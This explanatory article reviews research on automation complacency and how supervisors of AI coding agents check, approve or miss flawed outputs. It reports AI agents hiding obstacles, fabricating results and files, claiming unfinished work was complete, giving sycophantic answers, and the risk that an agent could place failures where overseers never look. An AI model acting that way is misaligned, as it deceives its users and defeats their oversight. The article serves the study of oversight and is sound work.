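# How often human supervisors challenge misleading AI agent outputs, and how to measure automation complacency

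## What the supervisor of an AI agent does, and how supervision fails

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser, a file system or a company's accounting software, with limited human direction. Its supervisor is the person who can approve, reject, correct or stop what it does. This is often the user. For example, a developer who asks an agent to repair a program may be the only person who checks the repair. Such checks can fail for many reasons, including automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its actual reliability and the stakes warrant. The term comes from aviation, and researchers now apply it to people who supervise agents.

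*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, gives the example of an agent asked to file the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and vendor, chooses an expense category and submits the claim through the employer's system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may pause to ask whether it should look up the expense policy, then continue once it has an answer. Unlike a simple chatbot, which answers a question and leaves the rest to the user, an agent uses the result of each action to choose the next, so an early mistake can carry through to later steps.

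Much of the evidence on day-to-day supervision comes from software developers. In a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 31% of developers reported using agents. A smaller follow-up in April 2026 found 59%, according to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents.

### Approving, reviewing and watching

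In some supervision, the agent asks for permission before it takes a particular action. In Anthropic's example, a user might let the agent read a calendar freely but require it to ask before sending an invitation. Coding agents can make dozens or hundreds of these requests a day. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the whole plans it presents for approval. In August 2026 the company began replacing the prompts, by default on individual and team subscriptions, with an automated check that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. Those users can still choose to approve each command by hand.

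Supervisors can also review finished work, much as an editor does. A developer asks for a new feature, waits, then reads the changed lines before accepting the code. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, and the developers talked about this kind of supervision most. One read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, while another, building a throwaway demo, was happy to let the agent "run wild". Between these extremes, people took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, or assuming the agent had done what its plan described. These shortcuts are understandable, given that in the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of developers found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code and 69% agreed that line-by-line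 review could not keep up with what agents produce.

A supervisor can also watch the agent while it works and interrupt it, for example if it starts rewriting files unrelated to the request. Evidence on how many people do this is mixed. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched the agent work. They gave it small tasks, glanced at the log if at all, and noticed trouble through indirect signs such as an unusually long run. A year later, 57% of respondents to a survey by Wu and colleagues reported that they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Habits may have changed, but "watching" in a questionnaire also covers anything from close reading to an occasional look.

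Supervisors who are careful in one of these activities are not reliably careful in another. Wu and colleagues found that, of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command or reading a sensitive file, without close review. The share among the other developers was 67%, a difference small enough to be chance. This matters because a command can delete data, and a file read can expose a password, without leaving any trace in the finished code.

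Knowing about the dangers did not seem to help either. Of the developers who were aware of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The association remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions without close review. The developers were reporting on their own vigilance, and the sample was never meant to represent all developers. Their answers are good evidence that supervisors know they skip checks, but they cannot show how many bad actions get through.

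### Outputs that look right

A misleading output is an agent's action, answer or report that looks acceptable but is wrong, harmful or slanted. Suppose a supervisor asks an agent for the cheapest hotel near a conference, and the agent recommends the Park Hotel although a cheaper one is across the road. The agent may have made an honest error by reading a price that left out the tax. It may have slanted the recommendation, passing over the cheaper hotel because the supervisor had mentioned liking the Park. Or it may have deceived the supervisor by making up prices to hide a failed search.

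All of these have counterparts in real systems. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues about code that referred to nonexistent components. Slant often takes the form of sycophancy, meaning answers that follow a user's stated preferences rather than the facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes sycophancy as common in general-purpose AI. For deception, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites experiments in which agents concealed from the user that they had run into obstacles. The agents supplied unsupported results, substituted other sources for ones they could not reach, or fabricated files.

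The definition leaves aside whether a machine can deceive "deliberately" in the sense that a person can. Sometimes the intention is a human's, as when an attacker hides instructions in an email that the agent will read. In every case the supervisor sees the same confident sentence saying that the Park Hotel is the cheapest. The screen doesn't show what caused the claim, and only checking the actual prices would reveal that it is false. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% of respondents often met agents that claimed to have finished while parts of the work were missing or broken. That figure also doesn't distinguish blunders from cover-ups, and the developers themselves may have had no way to tell them apart.

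Many agents display a running account of their reasoning, but this helps supervisors less than one would hope. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that about a tenth of the time, the agent was wrong about why it had done something but sounded very confident. Deception is a particular concern because, as Mitchell and colleagues warn, an agent able to predict what its overseer will not inspect could place its failures there, whereas honest errors can turn up anywhere, including in the parts supervisors habitually check.

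### Automation bias and automation complacency

A supervisor can challenge a misleading output by rejecting, questioning, correcting or escalating it. Researchers usually attribute a failure to do so to automation bias or automation complacency. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other available evidence, while automation complacency is putting too little effort into looking for that evidence. The resulting mistake is called an omission error when the supervisor misses a problem that the system did not flag, and a commission error when the supervisor acts on the system's wrong advice.

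For example, a bookkeeper might supervise an agent that checks invoices and flags suspicious ones. A supplier bills twice for the same delivery, the agent doesn't flag it, and the bookkeeper, who stopped opening unflagged invoices months ago, pays. Complacency explains this omission error well. The next week, the agent flags a genuine invoice as a duplicate and recommends refusing payment. The bookkeeper reads a signed note proving that there were two deliveries but assumes the agent had a good reason and refuses to pay, which is a commission error and a clear case of automation bias.

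Now suppose that the note had been in a drawer and the bookkeeper had never opened it. The mistake is still a commission error, since the bookkeeper acted on wrong advice, but its cause looks much like complacency. An observer who sees only the refused payment cannot tell which of the two occurred. Because of such overlaps, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) treats complacency and bias as different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, although earlier research had usually considered them separately. According to the paper, complacency appears when people's attention is divided between the automated task and other tasks they must do by hand. The bookkeeper's habit also isn't necessarily a fault. If the agent hardly ever misses anything and the sums are small, opening every invoice would waste the day, so the definition of complacency refers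 to the system's real reliability and to the stakes.

Bengio and colleagues conclude that automation bias persists with the new AI tools. Older research in aviation and monitoring tasks found both kinds of error with automated systems that used no AI. For AI, Bengio and colleagues cite evidence from medical diagnosis and other assisted decisions, and a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, and when they held more favourable attitudes towards AI. The finding about effort is directly relevant to agents, because approving an agent's command takes one keystroke, while finding out what the command would do can take several minutes. But according to Bengio and colleagues, the size of the bias and how long it lasts appear to vary with the task, the interface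 and how far people must answer for their decisions, so a rate measured on one job is a poor guide to the rate on another.

### Why better automation makes the supervisor's job harder

The problem is older than AI agents. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described it in industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate what they can, and leave the operator to do the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, monitor the machine, and take over when it fails. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice at manual control. But operators have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the plant needs unusually skilled control. They also lack a feel for the plant's current state. People who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't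 have that time.

Monitoring is also difficult. Vigilance experiments found that even highly motivated people can watch a display effectively for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. Bainbridge remarked that making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The plant uses a computer because it decides faster and more accurately than the operator, yet the operator must judge whether it has decided well. In practice, the operator can judge only whether its decisions seem acceptable, and a misleading output does seem acceptable. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", and concluded that the most successful ones, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

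Some modern evidence supports the point about skill. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours unaided was about 6% lower three months after they began working with AI support. They say research on such effects is at an early stage, and reading an agent's code is a different skill from examining a patient.

Mitchell and colleagues apply a sharper version of Bainbridge's argument to agents. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" and that the way companies now build agents makes this worse. Users must pursue their own task while also acting as safety inspector, relying on a stream of plans, tool calls and explanations that arrives faster than anyone can read it. Repeated requests for permission produce "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers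 train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour smooth summaries and easily skimmed plans, which make scrutiny even less likely.

Surveys and interviews show supervisors skimming, but the claim that supervising agents weakens the abilities it requires rests on studies of other AI tools and on developers' accounts of themselves, and the feedback loop is still a hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a plan is already running. Anthropic's figures are consistent with the argument about design. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single requests, so they have evidently not lost the ability to object. They may object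 more when the interface gives them something worth judging, though a plan also contains more to disagree with as a matter of taste.

Differences between new and experienced users are just as hard to interpret. The news site The Decoder, reporting on a study by Anthropic, said that new users of Claude Code let the agent run with automatic approval of every action in about 20% of their sessions, and that experienced users give it more freedom. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, as Wu and colleagues note from Anthropic's records. This could be complacency growing with habit, or it could equally be well-founded trust, with users shifting their attention from approving each step to watching the work as a whole.

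A supervisor's approval rate doesn't show how often they object when they should. Suppose three in every hundred commands are dangerous. A supervisor who stops exactly those three approves 97%, and so does one who stops three harmless commands and lets all the dangerous ones run. Telling these two supervisors apart requires a list of which commands were dangerous, and in ordinary work nobody has one.

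## Early laboratory experiments on monitoring automation

Researchers who build an automated system for an experiment can plan its mistakes in advance. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, did this with a flight simulation on a personal computer. Forty people took part across two experiments, in four 30-minute sessions. They had to track a target by hand, manage the aircraft's fuel and monitor its systems for malfunctions. An automated routine handled the malfunctions it detected, and the participants had to catch the ones it missed.

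The researchers varied the routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level, for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose routine had changing reliability. The paper presents this as the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance.

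High reliability alone does not seem to explain the result, because the constant condition included people whose routine was consistently poor. Perhaps a routine that gets worse every few minutes keeps reminding people to check it, while people with a steady routine settle into a habit, whether the routine is good or poor.

The effect disappeared when monitoring was the participants' only task. They then detected failures very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability. So the failures were visible enough, and the busier participants missed them because they lacked spare attention. Someone who is steering performs worse as soon as they look away from the target, whereas skipping a glance at an automated system usually has no consequences. A developer who writes code by hand while an agent works on another part of the program faces a similar choice. The result is less informative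 about supervisors who only watch, because the sessions lasted just 30 minutes, about the limit for effective watching in the vigilance research that Bainbridge cited.

### Aids that stay silent or give wrong advice

The routine in that experiment could fail only by missing something. Many automated aids also recommend actions, so they can lead people into commission errors. The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied both kinds of mistake in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students that the group also published in 1999.

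Each student completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target lined up with the symbol for their own aircraft, and had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. The eight flights included 100 such events. Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could make mistakes, but said the gauges and the map were always accurate.

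The researchers deliberately seeded errors in the aid's output to see whether people would object. The aid stayed silent in six of the 100 events, and in another six it recommended something that the gauges or the map contradicted. This failure rate of 12% is high compared with most working systems, though rarer failures raise other problems.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without an aid. (Skitka's discussion section gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but 2.44 misses in six implies 59%.) The scoring was lenient, since pressing any button, even a wrong one, counted as noticing the event. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

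Students who had the same steering to do but no aid spotted nearly all of these events, so the difficulty of spotting them doesn't by itself explain the 41%. The aided students also didn't use the attention they saved to steer better, as the two groups' tracking scores did not differ significantly.

All the same, the aid raised the total score. The middle row of this table comes from subtracting the first row from the last.

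| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events on which the aid was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid led to about 11 more correct responses where it worked and about six fewer where it failed. Students were therefore better off with it unless a mistake on one of the 12 failures was more than about 1.8 times as serious as an ordinary mistake. A student who checked the gauges after each announcement and kept watching them in between could have outperformed both groups.

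The aid announced 94% of events, but the students' average estimate was 81%, so a belief that it was nearly perfect does not explain their errors. Students who said afterwards that the aid had let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors, with a correlation of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. However, only 39 people filled in the questionnaire, and they did so at the end, so having relied on the aid may have influenced how they described it.

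Professional pilots also made these errors. Mosier, Skitka, Heers and colleagues (1998) had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated flights that gave them opportunities for both kinds of error. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who reported feeling accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. This link emerged only in an analysis after the fact, so it may be that careful pilots also tend to feel accountable and that the feeling itself has little effect.

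### Why a missed failure does not prove complacency

The main evidence of complacency in these experiments was that people missed failures. In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to treating this as evidence of complacency. They wrote that to call behaviour complacent is to "blame the operator for failure to detect signals" (quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance). Someone with several things to watch cannot watch them all constantly, so even an operator who checks each one at the best possible frequency will be looking elsewhere when some failures happen.

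Suppose a gauge strays into its red zone for ten seconds and then returns to normal, as gauges did in Skitka's simulation when they were ignored. Anna glances at it every 30 seconds, so she catches one excursion in three. Suppose also that if she glanced more often, the extra steering mistakes would outweigh the extra failures she caught. Anna is doing the job as well as anyone could, and she still misses two-thirds of the failures. Ben glances at the gauge once a minute, which is too seldom by this standard, and misses five-sixths. If researchers plant a single failure, Anna and Ben will probably both miss it, and the researchers will learn almost nothing about which of them is complacent.

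The same doubt applies to the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues. Detection rates alone can't show whether participants whose automation had constant reliability looked at it too rarely, or whether those whose automation had changing reliability looked at it more than the job required. The doubt is weaker for Skitka's comparison, because the unaided students caught nearly everything while steering about equally well. But the aided students could still argue that their way of working earned them a higher total.

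Judging complacency requires a standard for how often people should check the automation. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, developed one for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. Their model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention among the tasks and identifies the one with the lowest penalty. The best pattern of checking was the same regardless of how reliable the automation was.

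Bagheri and Jamieson applied the model to data from earlier research. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, as one would expect if they were complacent. However, their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should get worse as people get used to a system that works. Bagheri and Jamieson took this improvement as evidence that complacency did not explain the poor monitoring. Their conclusion depends on the penalties in the model, and someone who considered a missed failure more serious might conclude otherwise.

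### Comparing the checks people made with the checks they needed

In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, researchers in Berlin, measured complacency more directly. They compared what people looked at before accepting an automated aid's advice with what people would have needed to look at to verify it. According to *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), a later report from the same laboratory, this was the first study to measure complacency this way.

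The Berlin experiments used a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft, which keeps oxygen, pressure, temperature and so on within their limits. When something breaks, an automated aid names the fault and suggests a repair. The operator can test the diagnosis against tank levels, gas flows and graphs of recent readings, but these stay hidden until the operator clicks on them, and disappear again after ten seconds. The computer's log of clicks therefore shows which readings each person opened. The researchers also worked out in advance which readings a person would need in order to verify each diagnosis. The score for a diagnosis is simple:

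verification score = needed readings that the person opened ÷ all needed readings

It runs from 0, for someone who accepts the diagnosis without looking at anything relevant, to 1 for a complete check.

For example, if an aid diagnoses three faults, verifying them might take two, three and four readings. An operator who opens both readings for the first fault, two of the three for the second and one of the four for the third scores 1.00, 0.67 and 0.25, an average of 0.64. Opening five irrelevant graphs as well would not change the average, so the measure does not reward unnecessary clicking. The average also does not depend on whether the aid's diagnoses are right. An operator who opens every required reading and still misses a failure scores 1.

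This answers much of Moray and Inagaki's objection, because researchers can observe checking on every diagnosis instead of inferring it from a few misses. But the measure's standard is a complete check, which isn't always worth the time, as with the bookkeeper's invoices. The standard was reasonable in the experiments because the researchers had explicitly warned participants to check the aid. Elsewhere, someone would have to decide how much checking the stakes justify before calling a score of 0.64 complacent.

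Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested 24 people using a diagnostic aid. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% followed the aid when its diagnosis was wrong, and that these people had generally been checking its diagnoses less thoroughly. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) found the same connection among 23 engineering students, though 74% of them followed the wrong diagnosis.

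The students in that second experiment worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid diagnosed the first nine correctly and made its one wrong diagnosis at the end. During those first nine faults, the students who would later catch the wrong diagnosis opened an average of 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who would later follow it. This difference appeared before the aid had made any mistakes in the test, when a count of missed failures could not have revealed it. Only about six students caught the wrong diagnosis, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Commission error rates also ranged from 21% to 74% in these similar experiments, so neither figure should be treated as the normal rate.

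### The attention account

These results helped connect complacency, which researchers had studied mainly in monitoring tasks, with the acceptance of bad advice. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, attributes both largely to people paying less attention to whatever the machine seems to be handling. People monitoring a system miss failures that trigger no alert, and people using a decision aid accept its diagnosis without looking at the readings that would contradict it. Because the machine is usually right, skipping these checks usually does no harm, so people have no reason to resume them. In the review's model, complacency and bias depend on the person, the situation and the automation together, so complacency is not a fixed trait of careless people.

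Manzey and colleagues later found that people can also open the right readings and fail to pay attention to them. They gave 42 engineering students one of three versions of the life-support aid, and had 14 others diagnose every fault by hand. One version only named the fault, one also listed the repairs, and one carried out the repairs if the student agreed. All three versions helped. Students with an aid diagnosed ordinary faults faster and got close to 100% of them right, compared with 91% for students without one.

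The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses in the main test and then a wrong one, which 18 of the 42 students followed. The version of the aid made no significant difference. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the fault was not unusually difficult.

Only seven of the 18 students had skipped a necessary check. The other 11 had opened every reading needed to see that the aid was wrong. Students who caught the error spent more time on each reading, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues compare this to "looking-but-not-seeing". The click times alone could not rule out that some students instead understood the contradiction and decided to trust the aid anyway. In either case, a verification score of 1 shows only that someone opened the evidence.

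This experiment gives limited support to the idea that checking declines as people get used to a reliable aid. Over the three blocks in which the aid was available, students opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential. They kept opening the essential ones at a steady rate, averaging 93.5%, which looks more like efficiency than complacency. They skipped slightly more of the necessary steps when checking took more work, completing 97.6% for faults that needed only two readings and 91.1% for faults that also required them to intervene in the system. Students whose aid carried out the repairs were the most likely to leave out those interventions.

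### Training, instructions and expertise

According to Parasuraman and Manzey's review, complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias also affects both, occurs in teams as well as individuals, and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Some of the experiments suggest that training cannot prevent automation bias but does have some effect.

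In a second experiment in Skitka's report, 144 students flew the same kind of simulated flights, either alone or in pairs. The researchers told some students that they could check the aid's recommendations and others that they must. They taught a third group about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" next to every recommendation. Neither the order to check nor the "Verify" prompt had a significant effect on either kind of error. A second crew member didn't help either, though this person also had multiplication problems to solve, so both members of the pair were busy.

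The lesson about errors substantially reduced how often students followed wrong recommendations. Those who received it still followed an average of 2.59 of the six (43%), compared with 3.84 among students who heard only that they could check. The lesson had no effect on how students responded to events that the aid failed to announce.

Letting people experience failures seems to work better than describing them, but the benefit is narrow. In Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's experiment, all the students heard that the aid might fail, and half also encountered two faults during training that the aid did not announce. In the test, these students opened about 19 readings a minute while the aid was reporting no problem, against 14 for the others. Of the students who had experienced failures in training, 18% missed the first unannounced fault in the test, compared with 80% of those who had only been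 warned. At the next unannounced fault, the difference nearly disappeared, with 18% and 22% missing it, presumably because the warned students had by then experienced a failure too. Each group had only about ten students, so one or two people could change these percentages substantially.

However, the students who had met faults in training that the aid did not report were no better than the others at checking the aid's diagnoses, and were about as likely to follow the wrong one. Conversely, Manzey, Bahner and Hüper found in 2006 that people who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not monitor the system any more closely when the aid reported nothing. People evidently learned that one function of the aid was unreliable and went on trusting the rest. That is sensible if the other functions are reliable, but it means that training would have to include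 failures of each important function. So would a test, since someone who is good at spotting wrong diagnoses may still miss faults that the aid does not report.

There is less evidence on expertise. Apart from the pilots, the participants in the experiments by Skitka and the Berlin researchers were mostly students who had recently learned the task, and their mistakes could not harm anyone. Experienced operators might check better because they know which readings matter, or worse because they have come to trust automation that has worked reliably for years. The pilots' errors show that professional experience doesn't remove the problem, but the pilots were also flying a simulation, in which researchers had arranged for the automation to fail.

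The pilots' own accounts were also unreliable. Mosier and colleagues found that when pilots described how they had reached their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. Researchers who want to know what someone checked therefore need a record made at the time, such as the click logs in the Berlin experiments.

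## What counts as a challenge: noticing, checking, recognising and correcting

Some of the Berlin students opened every reading they needed and still followed the wrong diagnosis. To challenge a machine's mistake, a supervisor has to suspect the right thing, open the evidence, understand what it means and act on it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) recorded how far people got through these steps while supervising a coding agent.

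The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One admitted they didn't look at much of what an agent did unless something wasn't working. Another recalled a made-up citation that "snapped me out of it". The experiment therefore compared hidden mistakes with obvious ones.

### An experiment with silent and visible defects

Thirty-six people, most of them intermediate Python programmers, each supervised an agent through six short tasks, such as merging overlapping class times or adding up members' charges. The agent wrote its code straight into the file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on examples of their own, question the agent and reread the requirements. Before handing in a task, they had to get the code to pass automatic tests whose contents they couldn't see. The instructions warned that these tests covered only basic functionality.

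For each participant, the agent wrote correct code on two tasks. On two others, its code contained a silent defect, a seeded error that broke one of the requirements but passed the tests. On the remaining two, the code failed the tests and a comment pointed out the problem. The tasks came in two rounds of three, with one of each kind per round, and the order varied between participants. After the first round, participants saw the results for their three solutions.

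One person did nothing on their last silent-defect task, which left 71 cases. Participants repaired the defect in 28 of them (39%). Most people checked something, though, so the repair rate alone understates how much they checked. The researchers found this by coding participants' messages to the agent and the tests they wrote, and combining these with the computer's logs.

| Step reached | Cases | What happened in the rest |
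|---|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the compulsory tests | 65 of 71 | 6 relied on the compulsory tests |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 40 | 23 made only generic checks, and 2 repaired the defect by another route |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 5 looked for a different problem |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 5 did not see what the evidence meant |
| Repaired it | 26 | 4 tried and failed |

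The two repairs made another way bring the total to 28. According to the paper's text, both came from reading and editing the code by hand, but a figure caption attributes one of them to a generic check.

The defect remained in 43 cases, and participants had relied entirely on the compulsory tests in only six of these. In 23, they had made extra checks that were too general to help, such as rerunning the example in the brief. Telling them to check the agent's work would probably have achieved little, because they were already doing so in some form.

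The reported rate also depends on which step counts as a challenge. Participants challenged 92% of the silent defects if any extra check counts, 45% if they had to recognise the defect (including the two repairs by another route), and 39% if they had to repair it.

### Why a generic check can reveal nothing

One task asked for a running total of each member's charges. The code had to add approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's code treated refunds as cancellations, so it ignored them too. Suppose a participant tries the code on a member with an approved charge of $40:

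| Test | Correct total | Total from the agent's code |
|---|---|---|
| $40 approved | $40 | $40 |
| $40 approved, $15 cancelled | $40 | $40 |
| $40 approved, $40 refunded | $0 | $40 |

The first test produces the right answer however many times the participant runs it. The second is more thoughtful, because the requirements mention cancellations, but it checks for a mistake the agent didn't make. Only a test with a refund exposes the defect, although a participant could also spot it by reading the code.

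Even the third test helps only someone who works out that the total should be zero. A participant might see $40, recognise it as the amount of the charge and move on. Something like this happened in the five cases where people produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it.

Many participants also delegated some of the checking to the agent. Dissanayake and colleagues warn that asking an agent to "check the code" can look like verification even if the supervisor has no idea where the code might fail. By contrast, one participant noticed that the example for another task did not test whether capital letters mattered, tested this, and found that the code failed.

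People often notice something odd before they do the check that reveals the error. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) studied how programmers judge AI-written assertions, which are lines of code stating what must be true of a function's result. Ten programmers thought aloud as they worked. In 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion to be wrong, they worked through an example on which it would fail. In 14 of those 18, they already doubted the assertion and used the example to confirm their doubt.

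Recognising a defect also differs from correcting it. Dissanayake and colleagues count the four failed repairs as failures of oversight, which makes sense for measuring whether bad code gets through. But a supervisor at work could refuse the code or ask a colleague to review it, and either would be a challenge. Counting only repairs measures programming skill as well as vigilance. Advanced programmers repaired 57% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. People with more experience of using agents did no better.

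### What confidence, time and eye movements reveal

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three measures of oversight. For perceived oversight, participants rated from 1 to 5, after each task, how confident they were that the solution met all the requirements and how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions. Behavioural oversight is the observable actions they took to look for evidence, such as reading code, running tests or questioning the agent. Effective oversight is whether they found and repaired the defect.

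Participants' confidence was almost useless for identifying missed defects. They rated it at 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases they missed (79%). In the first round, their confidence averaged 4.30 when they repaired the defect and 4.12 when they didn't. Kaufman and Murali found much the same in their main experiment, where 86 programmers recognised 74% of correct assertions but only 49% of incorrect ones. The programmers' confidence averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 whether they were right or wrong.

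Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, but mainly for comparing the same person across tasks. Of the sixteen participants who repaired one silent defect and missed the other, ten rated themselves more thorough on the task where they succeeded, and one rated themselves less thorough. Participants who gave higher ratings did not check more than those who gave lower ones, perhaps because people used the scale differently. The ratings also came after the task, so finding a defect may have made people feel that they had been thorough.

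Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone on repairing the defect. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, participants only had to give a verdict. They took an average of 123 seconds when they correctly rejected a wrong assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one. So catching errors seems to take longer even when there is nothing to fix.

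However, time spent is a poor guide to whether people catch defects when the tasks differ. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the task where one in 12 caught the silent defect, and 6.1 minutes on the billing task, where nine in 12 did.

Participants also spent more of their time not typing on tasks where they repaired the defect (62%) than on tasks where they missed it (43%). They may have been reading the code or thinking about what could go wrong. Typing rate and the amount of mouse movement didn't distinguish the two outcomes, so software that treats frequent typing as a sign of attention could easily mislead an employer.

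The researchers also recorded eye movements with smart glasses. Across all cases, participants who repaired the defect fixed their gaze on fewer points per minute than those who didn't (147 compared with 167). But the 16 people who caught one defect and missed the other made about seven more fixations per minute on the task where they succeeded. After the researchers adjusted for time on task and other factors, the relationship between fixation rate and repair was too uncertain to be useful.

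Heart and breathing measurements from a watch didn't distinguish success from failure either. They mostly showed people becoming calmer during the session. Averaging over a whole task could have hidden brief reactions, so these results don't rule out a physical sign of suspicion, but they offer no practical way to detect one.

Some questionnaires aim to measure how prone a person is to complacency in general. According to *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of such instruments, the older Complacency Potential Rating Scale has 20 questions about attitudes to automation, which people answer before they start the task, so it doesn't measure any trust they learn from using the system. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, developed a newer scale for the same tendency, which they distinguish from trust. These scales could help explain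 why one supervisor checks less than another, but they don't record whether either checked.

### Learning from failures

Participants repaired 18 of 35 silent defects (51.4%) in the second round, up from 10 of 36 (27.8%) in the first. They made an extra check about equally often in both rounds, in about 92% of first-round cases and 91% of second-round cases. But in the second round they checked something relevant in 63% of cases, up from 50%, and recognised the defect in 54%, up from 31%. Only the gains in recognition and repair were statistically significant after the researchers accounted for differences between tasks.

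The reason is hard to identify, because all participants had both seen their first-round results and had more practice. One participant said that an unexpected failure suggested there might be "a trap in the questions". People who know that researchers are planting errors have a reason to look for them that supervisors at work usually lack. Participants' confidence barely changed.

Seeing the agent fail visibly may also have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. The difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty and is consistent with the idea that a single success is enough to restore trust.

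This is weak evidence, as Dissanayake and colleagues acknowledge, because those 11 cases came from just six people. The fall to 9% is also odd, because participants caught about 40% of silent defects overall, whether these came before or after the visible failure. If a failure made people more careful and the effect then wore off, the rate should have returned to around 40%. The lower rate would mean people became less careful than they were at the start, unless it was largely chance.

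The results also varied between tasks, from 75% for the billing task to 8% for the class times task. In the class times task, the code wrongly merged two classes if one ended exactly when the next began, and a participant who didn't test that case would see nothing wrong. With different tasks, the overall rate of 39% could have been much higher or lower, so deciding how difficult to make the seeded errors is a separate design problem.

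One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem to deserve as much effort, so some missed defects may not have been complacency.

### Challenges that stop short of rejection

In ordinary work, supervisors often neither accept an output nor reject it outright. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from developers who had chosen to share their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent or pushed back on about 50% of prompts. By comparison, users reject 3% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's figures, but pushback is a much broader category that covers corrections, rejections and reports that something doesn't work.

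It also covers users who change their minds about what they want, which is not evidence that the agent made a mistake. But the coding rules treat "why did you use a list here?" as ordinary conversation, although a user might ask it out of doubt. The 50%, like an approval rate, is a share of all prompts, not just those that followed a mistake.

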